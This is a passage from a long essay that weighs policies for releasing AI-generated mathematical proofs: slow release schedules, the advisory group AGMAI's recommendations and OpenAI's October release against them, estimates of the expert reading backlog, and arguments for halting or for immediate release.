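A company that wanted to release results slowly would need a rule for when to release each one. The simplest is a fixed monthly quota, which has no known advocate and is only an illustration here. Outsiders could easily see whether the company was keeping to it, and university departments could plan seminars around it. But a quota would count all results equally, even though specialists might spend a year on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and an afternoon on its 21-move win at Snaky. Someone would also have to choose the order, presumably the company, which has commercial reasons to release the most spectacular theorem first.

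A company could instead release each proof once a named reader has understood it and is willing to explain it. This would turn Tao's rule of thumb into a condition on companies, which Tao has not proposed. AGMAI says that a mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks on it, but that papers nobody understands should be released too.

A case similar to the named-reader rule arose in late October. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quoted an AGMAI statement about work that OpenAI had asked certain scientists to lead. OpenAI had said it was delaying release until the Lean formalization was complete. AGMAI replied that the formalization was now complete by OpenAI's own account, that no scientific reason for delay remained, and that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access."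 The objection applies to other withheld proofs too, because the company chooses who reads a proof first, and those readers get a head start on every paper that builds on it.

Cohn's example of Shinichi Mochizuki shows a second difficulty with the named-reader rule. Mochizuki published a purported proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a, b and a + b. The wider community has never been able to follow it fully, even with a brilliant author there to answer questions. A company bound by the rule would have withheld such a proof indefinitely, and nobody outside the company could have searched it for mistakes or usable ideas.

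The company could instead publish, for example, statements first, then perhaps hints, and the full proofs last. OpenAI accidentally did part of this in September when it announced results without proofs, but it didn't describe the results either, so mathematicians could do little except worry. A list of statements would have been more useful, because even the bare answer to an open question can save people from trying to prove something false. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation at all if it had the right source of ready-made answers. OpenAI's model proved that it could, and Aaronson says most people in the field had expected the opposite. Researchers who knew only that the answer was yes could have started looking for the reason themselves.

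That suggests the last design, a period in which people may try the problem before the company publishes its proof. A loose precedent is First Proof, a test of AI systems that a group of mathematicians started in early 2026, using problems from their own unpublished research. They released ten questions and let anyone attempt them before releasing the answers. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, entrants had one week, and AI appears to have at least partially solved as many as eight of the ten.

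First Proof existed to measure AI, so this was a success by its own standard. But it is a warning for slow release, because everybody else's AI models could also work on the problems during a period meant for people. In September Tao (2026) compared good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, because anyone can make up endless questions but few are instructive. In the same thread he wrote that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort, which flattens the problem before the original project has reached its potential. A published list of solvable problems would be a much stronger trigger than a rumor. Companies would have to agree to leave the listed problems alone, and whether they could keep such an agreement depends on competition.

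Winning such a race might also be less satisfying than discovering something new. Sadhukhan enjoys finding an idea that turns out to be known already, but describes an additional happiness when it seems to be absent from the literature. Someone who found a proof during the trial period would know that a company already had one. Finding it could still be excellent practice for a student, and teachers have always set problems they know the answers to.

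### How long the backlog would last

Nobody has measured how much expert time the October release needs, but an example with round numbers makes clear which quantities matter. Assume that each of the 372 results takes 12 weeks of expert time to check and absorb, that an expert works 48 weeks a year, and that 300 specialists each give a tenth of their time. Then

372 × 12 = 4,464 expert-weeks, or 93 person-years,

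and the 300 specialists together are worth 30 full-time readers, so that

93 ÷ 30 = 3.1 years.

These readers get through ten results a month. If a company released results at that rate, the last one would appear after about 37 months.

The assumption of 12 weeks is the weakest part. It can be roughly checked against Wilton's remark to Proofs and Prompts that going through the proofs of at least thirteen results would take months. If "months" means six, that is about two weeks per result. Both figures could be right if six people each need to spend two weeks on a result before a field has absorbed it. But they may also conflict, and the answer depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

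| Expert-weeks per result | Total work | Time needed by 300 specialists at a tenth of their time | Results read per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 person-years | about 6 months | 60 |
| 12 | 93 person-years | about 3.1 years | 10 |
| 48 | 372 person-years | about 12.4 years | 2.5 |

If each result took two weeks of expert time, specialists would clear the whole release in about six months, and a schedule would hardly be worth the trouble. If each took a year, the last result would wait until 2039. The calculation also wrongly treats the 300 specialists as interchangeable. If a month's ten results included nothing in group theory, the group theorists would have nothing to read while the results they wanted stayed on the company's server. A sensible schedule would have to set a separate pace for each field.

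Releasing results slowly saves no reading time if the number of readers and their speed stay the same. In the 12-week case, the specialists need 3.1 years whether the company publishes all 372 results on the first day or ten a month. Publishing ten a month, however, delays the average result by about 18 months and prevents the specialists from choosing which of the 372 to read first.

Releasing results slowly can save time if releasing them all at once would reduce the number of readers. Suppose that after a mass release the available reading time fell by a fifth every year, because people retired early or students chose other subjects. The work would then take about 4.4 years instead of 3.1. If reading time fell by a third every year, readers would supply 30 person-years in the first year, 20 in the second and about 13 in the third, for a total that would never exceed 90. The work requires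 93, so about a dozen results would never be read. In that case, a schedule that kept everyone in the field would be well worth an average delay of 18 months. If the decline were only a few percent a year, it probably wouldn't be.

Growth in the supply of readers while results wait could also favor slow release, but only if the slow pace causes it. Students might, for instance, enter a field with a steady flow of new results and avoid one with a large backlog of unread ones. However, a doctorate usually takes four years or more, so a student who started on the day of the first release would still be in training when the last one appeared 37 months later. Better AI tools could help sooner, but they would help just as much if every result were already public. If they halved the reading time to six weeks, the specialists could finish in about a year and a half, and a company still releasing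 ten results a month would be holding them up.

All of this assumes a single release. Suppose a company produces 20 results a month and releases ten, so its stock of withheld results grows by ten every month. After five years it holds 600, and a new result at the end of the queue waits another five years. As long as results are produced faster than people can read them, the wait grows without limit. The only ways to stop this are to find more readers, produce less, or give up on people reading everything.

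The gap may be far larger than two to one. OpenAI reported more than 100 solved problems on September 21 and released 372 groups of results on October 6. If the two counts describe the same kind of thing, the company added up to 270 in fifteen days. Releasing 270 at ten a month would take more than two years. If the company kept producing results at that rate, someone would have to choose which ones to release, because the schedule would allow fewer than one in fifty.

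## The case for prompt release with support for human readers

Under AGMAI's plan, companies would publish their results promptly and then pay for people to work out what the proofs mean. Readers would still fall behind, but they could choose what to read first, and nobody would have to decide which one result in fifty deserved to be published.

### How AGMAI began

In September 2026 a group of Fields medalists criticized AI companies in the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI responded by approaching some mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, introduced the group on September 21. OpenAI announced the same day that its model had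 solved more than 100 problems, and the group's first task was to advise the company on how to release those results.

The nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten have won the Fields Medal, and all nine hold positions at prominent institutions in Europe or the United States. According to AGMAI, members accept no payment for this work and have no decision-making power at any company. InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a story in The Verge, reports that some mathematicians, including one AGMAI member, called the way the group formed confusing.

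Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, gives four reasons for taking part. First, recent releases had shown "abject levels of scholarship," and mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterwards. Second, ignoring the companies would not settle the questions AI raises about attribution and understanding. Third, refusing would make it easy for OpenAI to portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. Fourth, Hairer had signed the Fields medalists' statement, which called on the companies to help fix the problem. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by then, and he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first opportunity to talk to the companies.

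Hairer also conceded that nine people could not represent the whole profession, and that companies might ignore their advice or use it for publicity. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards. He thought mathematicians would do better to organize themselves.

Hairer's worry about publicity soon looked reasonable. OpenAI cited AGMAI's advice when it released the 722 manuscripts. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI after ignoring the group's first request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models.

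### The survey and the three principles

AGMAI invited comments through a public form on September 21 and published its recommendations eight days later, after receiving more than 600 replies. Its account of the survey gives no percentages and does not separate the answers about timing from the rest. AGMAI explains that the survey asked about a specific situation in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details. That kind of delay is especially bad for working mathematicians, because any of them might be working for a year on a problem that the company had already solved. The survey is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against gradual release, since some of the people who wanted OpenAI to end this uncertainty might still have accepted a schedule under which it named all the problems at once and published the proofs over several months.

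The recommendations follow from three principles. Companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. If they release work that nobody understands, they have to make sure that people come to understand it, which includes paying for the work this takes. But mathematicians must lead this work, and companies should not direct it even when their own models produced the results.

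The second principle answers a complaint that also motivates slow release: a company can generate proofs cheaply and leave everyone else with the work of reading them. Slow release would spread that work over more time, whereas AGMAI would have the company pay for it. Under the third principle, the company would not choose which projects to fund, because it could pay people to study its most marketable theorems or favor readers who were likely to praise them. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions, which already have procedures for distributing money, to make these decisions instead of the companies or AGMAI itself. The amount of funding should depend on how important and complex the results are. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) gives grants and conferences as the main forms of support.

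### What companies should publish

A paper follows normal academic practice if a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it. Most of AGMAI's detailed advice concerns papers that nobody understands yet, not even the people who prompted the model.

Before releasing such a paper, the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the same ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI points out that language models now make such improvements easy, so companies should not leave them to mathematicians. If the models can't reach the usual standard, the company should do its best and then pay people to finish the rewrite.

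Each result should come with the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and an estimate of the cost. The company should also explain how AI came to work on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should add a document covering all of them that reports how many problems of similar difficulty the models failed to solve. Without the number of failures, readers can't tell whether a success was typical or lucky.

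AGMAI wants formal proofs as far as possible, but if formalizing a proof would cause an unacceptable delay, the company can release the paper and state clearly how much of it a computer has checked. The recommendations are less clear about whether speed also takes priority over good writing, and the October release made that question important.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of October 6 |
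|---|---|
| Release as soon as possible | Came one week after the recommendations |
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Citations were incomplete; OpenAI promised better ones in future |
| Write each proof as a readable paper | Quality varied widely; OpenAI promised better exposition in future |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
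| Record later changes | OpenAI keeps a public revision history |
| For each result, disclose the model, prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost | The announcement mentions only "an internal frontier model"; ten proofs had prompts and summaries; OpenAI gave an average for computing |
| Formalize where possible | About 42 percent of the manuscripts had complete Lean proofs |
| Report failures and explain the choice of problems | OpenAI reported about 4,000 attempts; Wilton complained that it did not explain its choice |
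| Fund understanding through independent nonprofits | OpenAI promised workshops, conferences and special programs, without saying who would choose them |

OpenAI did fairly well on the requests it could meet with files and numbers it already had, and worst on writing and citations, which would have taken more work. One week is very little time to improve 722 manuscripts, even with AI, and a company in a hurry can use AGMAI's first principle as an excuse. But a short delay would probably have been worth it. If better drafts had saved experts one week of reading per result, a delay of perhaps two or three weeks would have saved them 372 weeks of work, or nearly eight person-years. AGMAI's recommendations don't rule out such a delay.

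The disclosures were also less informative than they look. Readers can learn almost nothing from the average for computing about the zeta result, the most famous theorem in the release, because, as Leech and colleagues note, OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure. They also object that OpenAI called its ten compressed summaries "reasoning traces." The objection to the label is fair, though AGMAI had asked only for summaries.

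Who controls the repository affects anyone who builds on these papers. AGMAI asks for permanent identifiers and a record of modifications, so that a citation still leads to the right version after somebody repairs a proof. OpenAI's revision history helps with this, but the company can still change or remove the whole collection at any time. AGMAI also wants readers to be able to comment on papers where they are stored, which would let later readers see gaps that others have already found.

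### An AI-generated proof that two experts rewrote first

The day before OpenAI's release, computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The paper is an example of publishing a proof after somebody has understood it.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Standard methods take about n² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponent. The other problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, for which the corresponding exponent was 3. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement saves only about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring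 constant factors. The results matter because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm, and those arguments no longer hold.

According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two human authors then simplified and strengthened it. Readers could therefore ask the authors to explain the paper, whereas readers of OpenAI's manuscripts had nobody to ask. The authors' improvements also support Tao's and Thurston's view that understanding a proof is part of making mathematical progress. This is only one example, though, and the model might have found some of the same improvements if asked.

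This case fits AGMAI's recommendations and also closely resembles slow release, since the proof stayed private until two people had understood it. When no suitable reader is available, however, slow release would keep the proof private, while AGMAI would publish it with a warning and fund people to study it.

It would be hard to treat all 372 groups of October results like the 3SUM paper. Two experts for each would mean 744 assignments, and many would go to the same people. The company would also have to give its chosen readers the kind of head start that AGMAI objected to in late October.

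### Whether money can produce readers

More money can't quickly increase the number of people who can read these proofs. If OpenAI funded a hundred new doctoral positions tomorrow, the company might produce thousands more results before the students became specialists. Workshops alone don't solve this, because someone has to understand a proof before explaining it to other mathematicians.

But money can buy more time from people who are already experts. In the earlier 12-week example, 300 specialists giving a tenth of their time needed 3.1 years for the October release. Suppose grants paid other people to do some of their teaching and administration, so that they could give a quarter of their time. Together they would equal 75 full-time readers and would finish in about 15 months.

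This would not be very expensive for a large AI company. If a year of an expert's time costs $200,000 including overhead (an assumption, and the true figure varies a lot between countries), the 93 person-years of reading would cost $18.6 million, or $50,000 per result. Compared with Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of generation costs, understanding a proof would cost 50 to 500 times as much as producing it. A company that paid only for producing proofs would leave almost the entire bill to universities and volunteers.

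If OpenAI kept producing results at the pace it may have reached just before October 6, it would produce about 6,600 a year, and reading them would cost roughly $330 million a year. A company of OpenAI's size could perhaps afford that, but the work would also need more than 1,600 full-time expert readers, and no grant program could find them quickly. Funding can therefore help a lot with one large release, but it can't keep up with a continuous stream of results unless reading becomes much faster.

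Small fields would have trouble even with one release. If only three people can follow a paper, funding can buy at most three people's time, and they may prefer to work on their own research. Funding becomes more useful once one of them understands the proof, because colleagues learn a proof much faster in conversation than from a paper. A sensible program would therefore first pay a few people to read the proof closely, then hold a workshop.

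Access to the models might also make the reading faster. Alonso reports that AGMAI argues for equitable access, so that science does not divide into people who have the best models and people who don't. Capucci (2026) summarizes the argument on Mastodon as saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians access to frontier models. In principle, someone stuck on page 40 of a proof could then ask the model that wrote it why a step was necessary, much as Moshkovitz asked Astra about the Unique Games paper. OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October results. But people could also use that model to prove new theorems, so wider access might make each paper faster to read and still increase the backlog.

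### Places to read together

Public discussion could also stop readers from repeating one another's work. In September, Trombetti's *ProofForum* (2026) introduced a website where mathematicians can check AI-generated proofs, point out gaps, suggest corrections and eventually certify that a proof appears to be right. A proof would gradually acquire what Trombetti calls "collective mathematical confidence," and the site would record who had contributed. The site would also list the problems AI models had already attempted, so that several groups did not spend money generating the same proof.

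Such proofs need what Trombetti calls "humanization." Somebody has to remove detours, repair missing steps, connect the proof with earlier papers and explain its main idea. Turning fifty machine-written pages into five clear ones would count as a contribution, and so would noticing that a lemma in the proof is useful for something else. Such contributions give people a reason to read a proof even when they don't care much about the theorem.

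Trombetti tested the idea by submitting AI-generated papers without checking every detail. The papers contain claimed solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open problems in group theory. Trombetti thinks it would be useful for a reader to confirm one of the proofs, find a mistake, or recognize a known result. But submitting a proof is much easier than reading one, and Tao's example of the Erdős problems suggests that many proofs may wait a long time for a volunteer. If ProofForum doesn't attract enough readers, it will mostly store unread proofs.

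Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry for two days in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians build connected, curated repositories and expand publication formats to include databases, interactive work and exposition. Curators select and organize the material, so a number theorist with one free afternoon a week could learn from a well-curated repository which new proofs have a readable version and which other people have already simplified. OpenAI's GitHub collection offered little of this information in October.

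The summit also calls for lasting partnerships among universities, companies and government agencies, guided by mathematicians and centered on trainees. Flexible leave and joint appointments would let people move between these workplaces. Experts could then work with the models while they produce proofs, which might lead to more papers like the one on 3SUM. The partnerships would also bring mathematicians closer to the companies than AGMAI's plan does, since that plan routes funding through nonprofit institutions. The Association for Human Mathematics wants no such partnerships and has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

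Many of these proposals need time from the same people who would read the proofs. Someone has to curate the repositories, run the partnerships and judge new kinds of work when departments hire. Harvard CMSA acknowledges that many of its recommended changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

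## The case that AI companies should stop solving open problems

Under both AGMAI's plan and slow release, companies would go on generating proofs. Some mathematicians object to companies generating the proofs at all. They think an open problem loses much of its use to people when a company runs a model on it, before anyone decides when to publish the proof, so a slower schedule wouldn't prevent the damage.

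### What the Fields medalists argued

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint declaration. Tao posted it on his blog, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), and explained that it had grown out of a week of discussions among the signatories. His signature was notable because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, 2026).

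The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, and they think AI could speed up the real study of mathematics. They object to companies solving famous problems as a benchmark of a model's capability. Michael Harris of Columbia University had described the motive in June, saying in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the main companies are in "a competition to the death" and use mathematics to attract investment.

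According to the medalists, solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then worked into the subject. The solution was a proxy for understanding, and companies now pursue the proxy directly. The medalists say that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. They add that if no mathematician is willing to develop an AI system's ideas, those ideas never become part of the subject, and the chain by which mathematicians pass on knowledge breaks. They also warn that mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas."

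Slow release could help with most of this list, since it would leave time for writing, citing and finding readers. Only the worry about fertile ground would require companies to stop solving open problems, and the medalists give it one sentence. They write that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology, and that companies, mathematicians and society must address the issues urgently, but they don't ask for a halt or any other rule.

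The economist Tyler Cowen, who expects enormous benefits from AI for his own field, thought the medalists had given no argument that the outcome depends on the people in control (*The mathematicians rebel against AI*, 2026). M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, found it unsurprising that corporations have commercial goals. He thought the medalists had wasted a chance to reform mathematics' own institutions, which have counted papers for decades (*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Pachter added that mathematicians had not nurtured students and ideas with the care the declaration describes (*Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, 2026). These are fair complaints about the text, but OpenAI's response to the declaration led to AGMAI, which made a specific request of companies 18 days later.

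Timothy Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, picks out the passage about proxies and fertile ground as one he does not fully accept. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and many are somewhere in between. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong, and he feared a bitter split. (He also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free and early access to models but has never paid him.)

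The preference of Jacob Tsimerman, another medalist who didn't sign, can be turned into an argument for a halt. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). When a company solves such a problem, people like him lose the chance to solve it first, although someone who mainly wants to understand can still study the machine's proof.

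### From scholarly standards to total opposition

The mildest of the other proposals, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), asks for standards rather than a halt. The June 2026 declaration came out of a workshop at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It says mathematicians who work with companies should behave as they would expect colleagues to, by disclosing their tools, crediting earlier work and taking responsibility for the result.

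It says mathematicians choosing between AI tools should consider whether keeping to the profession's values is "worth a delay in obtaining results." This would delay the generation of proofs rather than their release. Someone who uses a small public system instead of a company's best model gets the proof later, and nobody has a finished proof in the meantime.

Alper and colleagues also explain why mathematics attracts AI companies. A computer can check formal proofs without human help, so a company can generate and check vast numbers of problems and train its models on the results. A company that gave up open problems could still train on solved ones. Its models would keep improving, and the open problems would be easier for them whenever the halt ended.

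Before giving any rules for release, AGMAI asks companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models," meaning models that other scientists cannot use. Capucci liked that this request came first and that AGMAI then described the practice as harmful to the mathematical community. The University of Toronto mathematician Marco Gualtieri had made a harsher version of the complaint in August in *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026), which accuses the leading American companies of trying to privatize scientific inquiry and sell it back by subscription.

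This is a good argument about access, but following it would do little to keep problems unsolved. A company could comply by releasing its model, and then anyone with a subscription could try the same problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July, is public. OpenAI did not comply, however, since its October manuscripts came from an unreleased model.

The Association for Human Mathematics addresses mathematicians instead of companies. Its founding announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), asks members to commit publicly not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text. Members can also pledge to keep AI out of their core mathematical work. On October 21 the group had 1,008 members, of whom 654 had made the optional pledge, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). After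 the October release, the association's *Statements* (2026) urged mathematicians in general, not just its members, to "discontinue their work with OpenAI" and described the release as a demonstration of power, not of scholarship.

A boycott by mathematicians would probably do little to stop companies from generating results, since OpenAI needed few mathematicians to produce the October ones. It could make such results less useful as advertising, because investors can't judge a theorem about elliptic curves and rely on someone respected to tell them it matters. But if the boycotters also ignored the papers, fewer people would be left to read what companies kept publishing, and the backlog would grow.

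Max Weinreich's *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* goes furthest, calling for "total opposition to artificial mathematics" (quoted by the computer scientist Boaz Barak in *Math after AI*). Weinreich wants mathematics departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. *The Line in the Sand* (Maier, 2026) presents the essay as a counterpoint to enthusiasm for AI solving mathematics.

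Barak asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result found with AI. This matters to number theorists, who now have a proof that Siegel zeros don't exist. If AI-free papers couldn't cite it, their authors would have to keep allowing for zeros they know don't exist. If they could, a paper could depend on OpenAI's theorem and still count as AI-free. Barak also argues that nobody who cares about applications can turn down discoveries because AI made them. This argument is hard to answer for mathematics as a whole, but it has less force against reserving a few jobs, which wouldn't prevent anyone else from using the discoveries.

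Barak's other example is chess, which is thriving even though computers play it better than anyone. He takes this as a warning against rejecting AI completely, even in competitive or recreational mathematics. Chess players do train with computers, but they compete under rules that forbid computer help, which is closer to Weinreich's idea than Barak allows. Chess also has the advantage that players can start a new game whenever they like, while only one solver can be the first to prove a theorem.

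### Whether a machine can use up a problem

The best reason for a halt is that open problems are a shared resource, as Wilton said after the October release and Tao suggested with his comparison to drinking water. Mathematicians use open problems to develop ideas, train students and measure how far a subject has come. If a company solves them in bulk to advertise a model, everyone else loses these uses without compensation.

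But water is gone once somebody drinks it, and a solved problem is still there to think about. Gowers gives an example from his own childhood. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with cubes, hoping to show that the difference between two consecutive cubes is never a cube. He wrote down the differences, then the differences between those, and so on:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

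7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

Gowers noticed that the rows always end in a constant, and that for nth powers the constant is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (for cubes, 3! = 6). He proved nothing about Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so Gowers learned all of this from a solved problem, though it may have helped that he didn't know it was solved.

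David Bessis's experience suggests that claiming a result can discourage others from working on it, even when there is no proof for them to read. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he calls his best theorem one that he never wrote down. He thought of it on the morning of his last invited conference talk and added it as a remark at the bottom of the final slide. He had already left academia to start a company, and he hoped that some young mathematician would work the theorem out properly. He now thinks this was foolish, because by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up." There could be other reasons why nobody did.

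The two stories are compatible if a solution takes away only the reward for being first. A child playing with cubes doesn't need that reward, but a researcher deciding how to spend three years usually does, at least under the profession's present rules. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records, and to spend more of their effort interpreting what AI finds. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly proposes academic credit for outstanding explanations. If departments adopted these ideas, people would still have plenty of rewarded work after a machine proved a result, but Tsimerman would not have the pleasure of proving it first.

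Human solvers also use up problems in this sense, and nobody has asked them to stop, but they work slowly, and usually someone can explain the method afterward. The speed of AI can be a difficulty in itself. OpenAI published its theorem about zeros beyond 7/8 on October 6. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and he published 17 million lines of Lean the same day (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Anyone who had read the October proof and set out to lower 7/8 to 3/4 for the zeta function had 45 days, which is hardly enough time to understand the argument, let alone improve it.

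OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried, so mathematics still had plenty of open problems in October. Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, doubts that even complete success would finish a subject. His example is the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. The October release made very little progress on the program's general problems. But even if it had solved them all, Calegari writes, thinking that this had "solved number theory" would be as naive as thinking that the periodic table solved chemistry. The periodic table gave chemists far more to do, and a good theory generally does the same for mathematicians. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose product is human understanding.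 If so, a machine that proves the theorems takes over the less important part of the work.

Famous problems are harder to replace than ordinary ones. The medalists call them "landmarks and lighthouses," and a problem earns that role when many capable people try it and fail. Without those failures, a solution would not show that somebody had found something new. A question posed last week has no such record, even if it is just as deep. If each release settled as many of the "top 500" open problems as the October one apparently did, five more releases would exhaust the list, and mathematicians would need decades to build another with the same history. The argument that problems are a shared resource therefore holds for the famous ones, at least when they are used to measure human progress, but it is much weaker for the thousands of ordinary questions that people use for practice.

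### Open problems and hidden answers

If AI companies stop working on open problems, the problems stay open, whereas slow release means that AI has already solved some of them and the proofs are waiting to be published. The two policies can look alike from outside because few new proofs appear in either case.

| | Companies stop solving open problems | Companies solve them and release slowly |
|---|---|---|
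| The problem | Stays open | Has a solution that the public can't see |
| Who knows the answer | Nobody | The company and anyone it chooses to tell |
| Someone who solves it after a year's work | Is the first to do so | Finds out later that a company already had a proof |
| Someone who needs the theorem | Waits until a person proves it, perhaps forever | Waits until the scheduled date |
| If the company abandons the policy | It has to run its model first | It can publish its whole stock the same day |

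The third row shows the main advantage of a halt. Under slow release, researchers might unknowingly repeat finished work. A company could prevent this by announcing which problems it had solved, but Bessis's experience suggests that people would then stop working on those problems. They would have no proof to study and little reason to look for one.

The fourth row shows the main drawback of a halt. People who want the theorem for some other purpose would lose more from a halt than from any release schedule. So would Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who in Proofs and Prompts welcomes machine-proved truths whether or not anyone understands them. Researchers would also go on trying to prove false statements. Under a halt, most experts might have gone on expecting the wrong answer to Aaronson and Kuperberg's question for years.

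A halt would also restore less than it seems to. Once a model can solve a problem cheaply, the problem stays open only because nobody has paid to run the model on it. People working on the problem would know this, and some would feel much as Gowers did when GPT-5.6 Pro solved two of his. As long as capable models were on sale, colleagues also couldn't easily tell whether someone who announced a solution had found it unaided. A halt would protect famous problems as a measure of human ability only if it covered public models and their users as well as the companies' own tests.

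Barak thinks that people will manage without a halt. Humans have always coped with complexity by inventing abstractions, which is how undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, and Barak expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way. People might not follow every step of a proof, just as nobody checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly. The manuscripts that OpenAI published in October don't support this expectation, since even specialists struggled to read them. But if later models learn to explain their proofs well, everything withheld under slow release could then be published, while a halt would leave no proofs to explain.

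The last row of the table slightly favors a halt. A company on a slow schedule could publish all its withheld results at once if it lost patience or a competitor pressured it. A company that had really stopped solving open problems would have no results to publish, but it could build up a stock within weeks at the pace OpenAI may have reached before its October release.

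## The case for immediate release and what delay would cost

A company that published every result as soon as its model produced it would never accumulate withheld proofs. It would also have less work than under AGMAI's plan, in which companies search the literature and rewrite each proof before publishing. Few people seem to defend immediate release in quite this form, but two mathematicians have supplied most of the argument for it.

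In a reply to the Fields medalists that Proofs and Prompts published in September, Timothy Nguyen grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding has always changed with the tools. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions, later on symbolic calculation, and more recently on numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They already cite the classification of finite simple groups, though it is more than any one person can absorb. On this view, understanding is "in some sense, a luxury," and mathematicians can also build on a formally verified proof that nobody has read.

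Nguyen also suggests that machine-generated proofs may usefully force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. This is Nguyen's strongest point against slow release, because people can't choose among proofs they haven't seen, and a schedule would leave the choice to the company. Nguyen's comparison with navigation is weaker. Finding longitude at sea once took great skill and attracted large rewards, and hardly anyone misses that skill now that ships navigate by satellite. But engineers still understand how satellite navigation works, so the comparison doesn't address mathematics that nobody understands.

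András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Juhász imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks but prefer to run experiments slowly because they learn more that way. Mathematicians who want to keep AI away from their problems owe the public an explanation if solving those problems has public value. If it has none, it is awkward to ask the public to pay for the work.

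Juhász was arguing against bans on AI, not against release schedules, so only part of the argument applies here. A problem can be important without being urgent. More people die with each month that a cure is delayed, although even cures have to wait for clinical trials. A month's delay to a theorem about infinite groups may matter only a little, and to few people. How much people lose for each month of slow release therefore depends heavily on the kind of result.

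OpenAI, for its part, pointed to AGMAI's advice, which favors speed, when it released the October manuscripts.

### Private knowledge

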